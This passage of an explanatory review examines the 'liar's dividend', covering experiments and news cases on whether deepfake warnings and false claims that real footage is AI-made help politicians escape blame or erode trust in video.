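Unwarned viewers could not tell the fake from the original in either the essential-oils clip or the bribery clip, so the quality of the deepfakes does not explain the difference between these two sets of experiments. Quality may explain why lessons work in some studies and fail in others. Geissler and colleagues' control group could already recognise many of the fake images, so the images had visible errors for the tips to point out. Vogler and colleagues used high-quality deepfakes, which may have had few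 errors for participants to find.

Timing is another possible explanation, because by 2023 unwarned viewers of the real bribery clip already leaned slightly towards calling it fake. But in 2024 unwarned viewers of the real influencer clip leaned towards calling it real, so suspicion did not simply rise from year to year. The two clips also differed in style and subject, and their viewers lived in different countries.

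Chance remains a plausible explanation. The experiments by Ternovski and colleagues deserve more weight on whether a general warning makes people call real video fake, because their groups were roughly nine to twenty-five times as large. A new experiment would need nearly 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one on the Romney clip.

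## Who gains when real footage can be called fake, and is trust in video falling?

In *Deep Fakes*, the legal scholars Chesney and Citron (2019) coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage that public doubt gives to people caught on real footage. These people benefit by denying something that happened, whereas most of the harms Chesney and Citron describe come from fabrications that persuade people of something that didn't. An accused person could support the denial with a fabricated video that contradicts the accusation, but Chesney and Citron consider this risky because someone may expose it. Calling the real recording a deepfake is easier and requires no technology.

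Chesney and Citron consider someone who faces an accusation backed by a genuine recording. Because the public has learned that video can be faked convincingly, viewers are readier to doubt any recording, and the accused person's claim that this one is fake sounds more plausible. Chesney and Citron conclude that this advantage, the liar's dividend, grows "in proportion to success in educating the public" about deepfakes. They expect existing distrust of the news to help liars too, and they think people who want to go on supporting a politician will use the possibility of a deepfake as an excuse. They fear that authoritarian leaders will benefit most, because when people cannot agree on facts, power goes to those whose opinions are most prominent.

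Chesney and Citron predicted that warnings would make people more suspicious of real video, that this suspicion would make denials more believable, and that liars would escape blame as a result. They supported the prediction with examples and earlier research on bias. The experiments Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow published in 2022 tested only whether warnings raise suspicion, since no politician in them denied anything.

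The prediction also assumes that educating the public mostly makes people suspicious. If it instead helped them tell real footage from fake, false denials would be harder to sustain.

### Does a false denial work?

In *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) summarise five survey experiments they ran with 15,287 American adults. Each participant saw a real story about an offensive or embarrassing remark by one of four former politicians, two from each party. In two experiments, some participants watched the remark on video while others read a transcript.

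The researchers then showed some participants a response they had written for the politician. In one version, the politician falsely claimed that the story was misleading or a deepfake, and said that nobody can know what is true with so much misinformation about. In another, the politician blamed political opponents for the supposed fabrication. A comparison group saw no response. Participants then said whether they would support, defend, vote for or donate to the politician. The table shows how much each false claim raised support, in standard deviations, in the two experiments that included video.

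| Politician's false claim | Text, February 2021 | Video, February 2021 | Text, November 2022 | Video, November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can know what is true | 0.19 | Not significant | 0.24 | Not significant |
| Opponents are behind it | 0.15 | Not significant | 0.21 | 0.14 |

Politicians kept more support after a written report of a scandal when they falsely called the story misinformation. In the February 2021 experiment, 44% of people who read about a scandal and saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who also read a false claim that the story was misinformation. Even supporters of the opposing party became somewhat more favourable to the politician.

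Denial failed against video in three of the four tests. People may find video harder to dismiss, but the design allows other explanations. The politician's response to a video alleged that someone had made a deepfake, while the response to a transcript only denied that the story was true, which is an easier claim to believe. People also tend to believe what they have come across before, and Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) point out in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material* that participants found half the videos somewhat familiar.

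The one success against video came in the later experiment, when more people knew about deepfakes. The share of participants who had never heard of them fell from 22% in February 2021 to 8% in November 2022. This fits Chesney and Citron's prediction only loosely. The claim that nobody can know what is true, which relies most directly on public uncertainty, still had no significant effect against video. The later experiment also took place just after an election, when blaming opponents may work better, and the researchers recruited its participants through a different company.

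It is also unclear whether denial works by making people doubt the story. Schiff and colleagues found no significant change in belief in the earlier experiments that included a group shown no response from the politician. In the last experiment, which used only text and asked more clearly whether the politician had really made the remark, belief fell from 44% to about 35%. Some of the extra support may come from something other than doubt, such as approval of a politician who challenges the media.

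Politicians denied true stories long before deepfakes existed, so those who benefit from a denial may not be benefiting from public awareness of fakes. One of the five experiments compared claiming that a story was misinformation with apologizing and with a simple denial that did not mention misinformation. The misinformation claim won more support than the apology, by 0.10 standard deviations, but did not do significantly better than the simple denial (a difference of 0.06, p = 0.17). These results, which again come only from text, do not settle whether politicians gain more from lying now that fakes are common.

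Grohmann and colleagues found stronger evidence that politicians can benefit from calling genuine video fake. In early 2024 they showed 182 people in Germany, most of them students, real footage of one of two American politicians slurring through a speech. They asked participants to imagine finding the clip on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk. Participants then read an invented statement in which the politician either apologised or called the video a deepfake. Those who read the deepfake claim rated the politician's leadership about 1.2 points higher on a seven-point scale than those who read the apology. They also leaned almost a point further towards judging the video technically manipulated.

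Comparing denial with an apology probably makes denial look more effective than it is. An apology confirms the accusation, so the gap between the two may partly reflect support the politicians lost by apologising. A third group that saw no response would have helped show how much. Grohmann and colleagues also estimated that doubt about the video accounted for only about 0.2 of the 1.2-point benefit. Even that estimate relies on a correlation, which could arise because people who thought well of a politician were more willing to believe the video was fake.

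Someone other than the person in a video can also call it fake. Hameleers and Marquart (2023), in *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!*, showed 788 Dutch participants an authentic video of Frans Timmermans of the European Commission arguing for joint action on climate change. Some then read a bogus fact-check saying that the climate lobby had made the video with AI. Others read a milder one saying only that the video contained inaccurate claims.

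Both fact-checks made the video less credible. In a pretest with 108 people, average credibility was 4.37 out of 7 without a fact-check and 3.78 with the deepfake accusation. In the main experiment, the loss was still detectable three days later. But neither accusation significantly changed support for the European Green Deal, the policy Timmermans was promoting. People found the deepfake accusation less believable than the milder one, yet it lowered the video's credibility about as much, so an accusation may make a video less credible even when people doubt the accusation.

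The size of the effect in the main experiment is uncertain. Three groups had seen no fact-check when they first rated the video, yet the ratings from two of them differed significantly from each other. The group that read the deepfake accusation gave significantly lower ratings than two of these three groups, but not the third. In Clark and Lewandowsky's study, a false label raised doubts about only one of the two real clips. People may also trust a supposed fact-checker more than a politician with an obvious motive to lie.

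None of these experiments randomly gave some participants a general warning before the denial. They tested whether denial can work, but not whether warnings make it work better. Testing the link that Chesney and Citron proposed would require showing a warning to some people and not others, then comparing how well a deepfake claim and an ordinary denial work in each group.

Schiff and colleagues report some evidence that fact-checking can eliminate the benefit of a false claim. They recommend that fact-checkers examine politicians' denials as well as the original stories. They also want the public to know about false claims of deepfakes, but concede that raising awareness can add to distrust.

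### Denials outside the laboratory

In February 2026 a video circulated in Nigeria that appeared to show Senator Adams Oshiomhole on a private jet with a woman's feet in his lap. His media aide dismissed it as AI-generated, according to a report by the Nigerian newspaper Premium Times carried by allAfrica. The fact-checking organisation Dubawa rejected that claim in *Oshiomole lied, viral video not AI-generated* (2026). It traced the video to a South African influencer's TikTok account and found no visual signs of AI. According to media reports that Dubawa cites, the influencer also said the video was not AI.

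The technical evidence was less clear. One detection tool gave Dubawa an inconclusive result. Gatekeepers News' *EBS Morning Drive Flags Viral Oshiomhole Jet Video With Lady As Deepfake* reports that a programme on Edo Broadcasting Service, in the state Oshiomhole once governed, used AI-assisted tools and judged the video a deepfake. The video's origin and the influencer's statement make Dubawa's opposite conclusion more likely, but viewers who wanted to believe the denial could cite the broadcast.

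A 2025 video of black bags falling from a White House window was less disputed. Black Dot Research's *Is this video of black bags being thrown out* concludes that the footage was real and showed routine maintenance. According to Particle News, Donald Trump told reporters that it was "probably AI" after his own press team had indicated that it was real. He also said that if something really bad happened, it might be possible to "just blame AI". Trump had little to gain from denying this harmless clip, but his remark about blaming AI describes the liar's dividend accurately.

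Claiming that real footage is fake can also fail. *«Είναι AI»* ("It's AI"), a Greek article by Vlachakis (2026), describes a 2023 lawsuit over a fatal Tesla crash. Tesla's lawyers argued that recorded statements Elon Musk had made at a 2016 conference might be deepfakes, although the video had been on YouTube for years. The judge called the argument deeply troubling and ordered Musk to testify under oath. Outside court, a politician who makes the same claim can often avoid answering questions about it.

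Some claims about fakes are too vague to count as false denials. After riots in France in October 2026, President Emmanuel Macron said that AI-generated images of events that had not happened were circulating. *Macron’s AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that he did not identify the images. News organisations had found fabricated images of the riots alongside real footage of violence, so Macron may have been right. But viewers could not tell which images he meant and might have doubted the real footage as well.

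These cases show that people use the excuse, but they provide little evidence of whether it helps them. To know whether Oshiomhole benefited, for example, one would need to know what voters would have thought if he had said nothing.

### When is it reasonable to trust video less?

The philosopher Don Fallis has argued that deepfakes reduce the amount of information that videos carry, including authentic ones. On this view, a video carries information about an event to the extent that seeing it changes how likely the event is. This depends on how much more likely such a video would be to appear if the event had happened than if it had not. In terms of odds:

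odds after seeing the video = odds before × P(video if it happened) / P(video if it did not)

Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 10% chance that an official took a bribe. If the official took it, there is a 20% chance that a recording will surface. If not, there is a 0.1% chance that somebody will release a convincing fake. A recording is therefore 200 times more likely to appear if the official is guilty, and seeing one should raise the viewer's estimate from 10% to about 96%. If the chance of a convincing fake rises to 2%, the same recording should raise the estimate only to about 53%. If fakes become as likely as real recordings, seeing one should leave the estimate at 10%.

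A guilty official can therefore benefit even if every viewer reasons well, because most people would hold the official responsible if they were 96% certain, but many would hesitate if they were 53% certain. The denial itself should make little difference to their certainty, because a guilty official would be about as likely to deny the accusation as an innocent one. A viewer who becomes much less certain just because the official says "deepfake" is giving the denial too much weight.

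Viewers are right to trust a kind of video less when it has become more likely to be fake, but they go too far if they overestimate that likelihood or apply the same doubt to every source. An anonymous clip of a politician just before an election deserves more caution than footage of a public event filmed by several independent witnesses, since a forger would have to make several fakes that agreed with each other. Viewers can learn from a general warning that fakes are possible, but not how common they are in a particular setting.

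*Do deepfake videos undermine our epistemic trust?* (Twomey, Ching and colleagues, 2023) cites researchers who think deepfakes may also do some good, by pushing people away from dubious online sources and towards material they can verify. That shift would preserve much of video's value as evidence. But it depends on people having sources they trust, and it would help less when a witness has only a single phone recording as evidence.

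### Has trust fallen?

In a 2020 experiment, Vaccari and Chadwick showed British participants either a deceptive version of the Obama deepfake or the full video, which reveals the deception. The deceptive version left more people uncertain but did not mislead significantly more of them. People who were more uncertain also trusted news on social media less, and Vaccari and Chadwick concluded that deepfakes may reduce that trust by creating uncertainty.

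The evidence for uncertainty is stronger than the evidence for lower trust. The researchers randomly assigned the videos, but they could not randomly assign uncertainty, and people who already distrusted online news may have been more likely to feel unsure. Twomey and colleagues also note that the experiment lacked a control group that saw no deepfake. The full version was itself a kind of warning, and without that control group, the experiment cannot show whether watching it raised or lowered people's trust.

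Twomey and colleagues looked for signs of such distrust during the war in Ukraine. They searched Twitter for posts from the first seven months of 2022 that mentioned deepfakes together with Ukraine, Zelensky or Putin. After removing duplicates, bare links to news articles and other unsuitable posts, they analysed 1,231 tweets in English, German and French. Of these, 60 called real media fake and only 11 correctly identified deepfakes. In another 85, users said fear of deepfakes had undermined their trust in footage from the war.

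Many of the false accusations were about one genuine video of Vladimir Putin, in which a visual glitch made his hand appear to pass through a microphone. Some users took this as evidence that he was ill or in hiding. These doubts spread without anyone caught in wrongdoing having to deny the footage. Such doubts can also hurt people who need viewers to believe a video. Vlachakis describes how Benjamin Netanyahu posted a genuine video from a café in 2026 to disprove rumours of his death, but many users called it AI and a detection tool rated it "96.9% AI".

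The tweet counts don't measure how often people misjudged real videos or deepfakes, because there may have been far more real clips than deepfakes, and the search found only tweets that used the word "deepfake". Someone who watched a real video and believed it would have had little reason to use that word. The sample also leaves out Russian and Ukrainian tweets and may include posts from false accounts. The tweets show that some people used the idea of deepfakes to reject real footage, but not how common this was or whether warnings caused it.

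A warning may have helped in one case. Before the invasion, the Ukrainian government warned that Russia might release a deepfake of President Volodymyr Zelensky surrendering. When hackers placed such a video on a Ukrainian news website in March 2022, Zelensky quickly debunked it, and 36 tweets in the sample treated it as expected. The fake was poor, so the warning may have made little difference. But people learned from it what kind of video to expect, which is more useful than knowing only that deepfakes exist.

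Experiments on denial have found little sign of damage to trust in the media. Schiff and colleagues found no significant drop in trust when politicians falsely called a story misinformation, compared with when they did not respond. Trust was 0.12 standard deviations lower after such a claim than after an apology, but that may be because an apology confirms that the media got the story right. Grohmann and colleagues found no significant difference even between a deepfake claim and an apology. People who thought the video was manipulated did trust the media less, but it is unclear which came first. Both sets of experiments tested a single denial, and repeated denials could have a larger effect.

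None of these studies tracks trust in video over time. The closest figures come from Schiff and colleagues, who asked about trust in the media in general. Among participants who saw a scandal but no response from the politician, 28% said they trusted the media in February 2021, 33% in April 2021 and 23% in November 2022. Each figure comes from a different group of people, and many things besides deepfakes could have affected their answers.

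Even a clear fall in trust in video would not show that warnings caused it, because deepfakes have become better and more common in the same years that people have heard more about them. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to warn some people at random, leave others unwarned, and follow both groups for months, measuring how much they believe real footage as well as how much they say they trust video.
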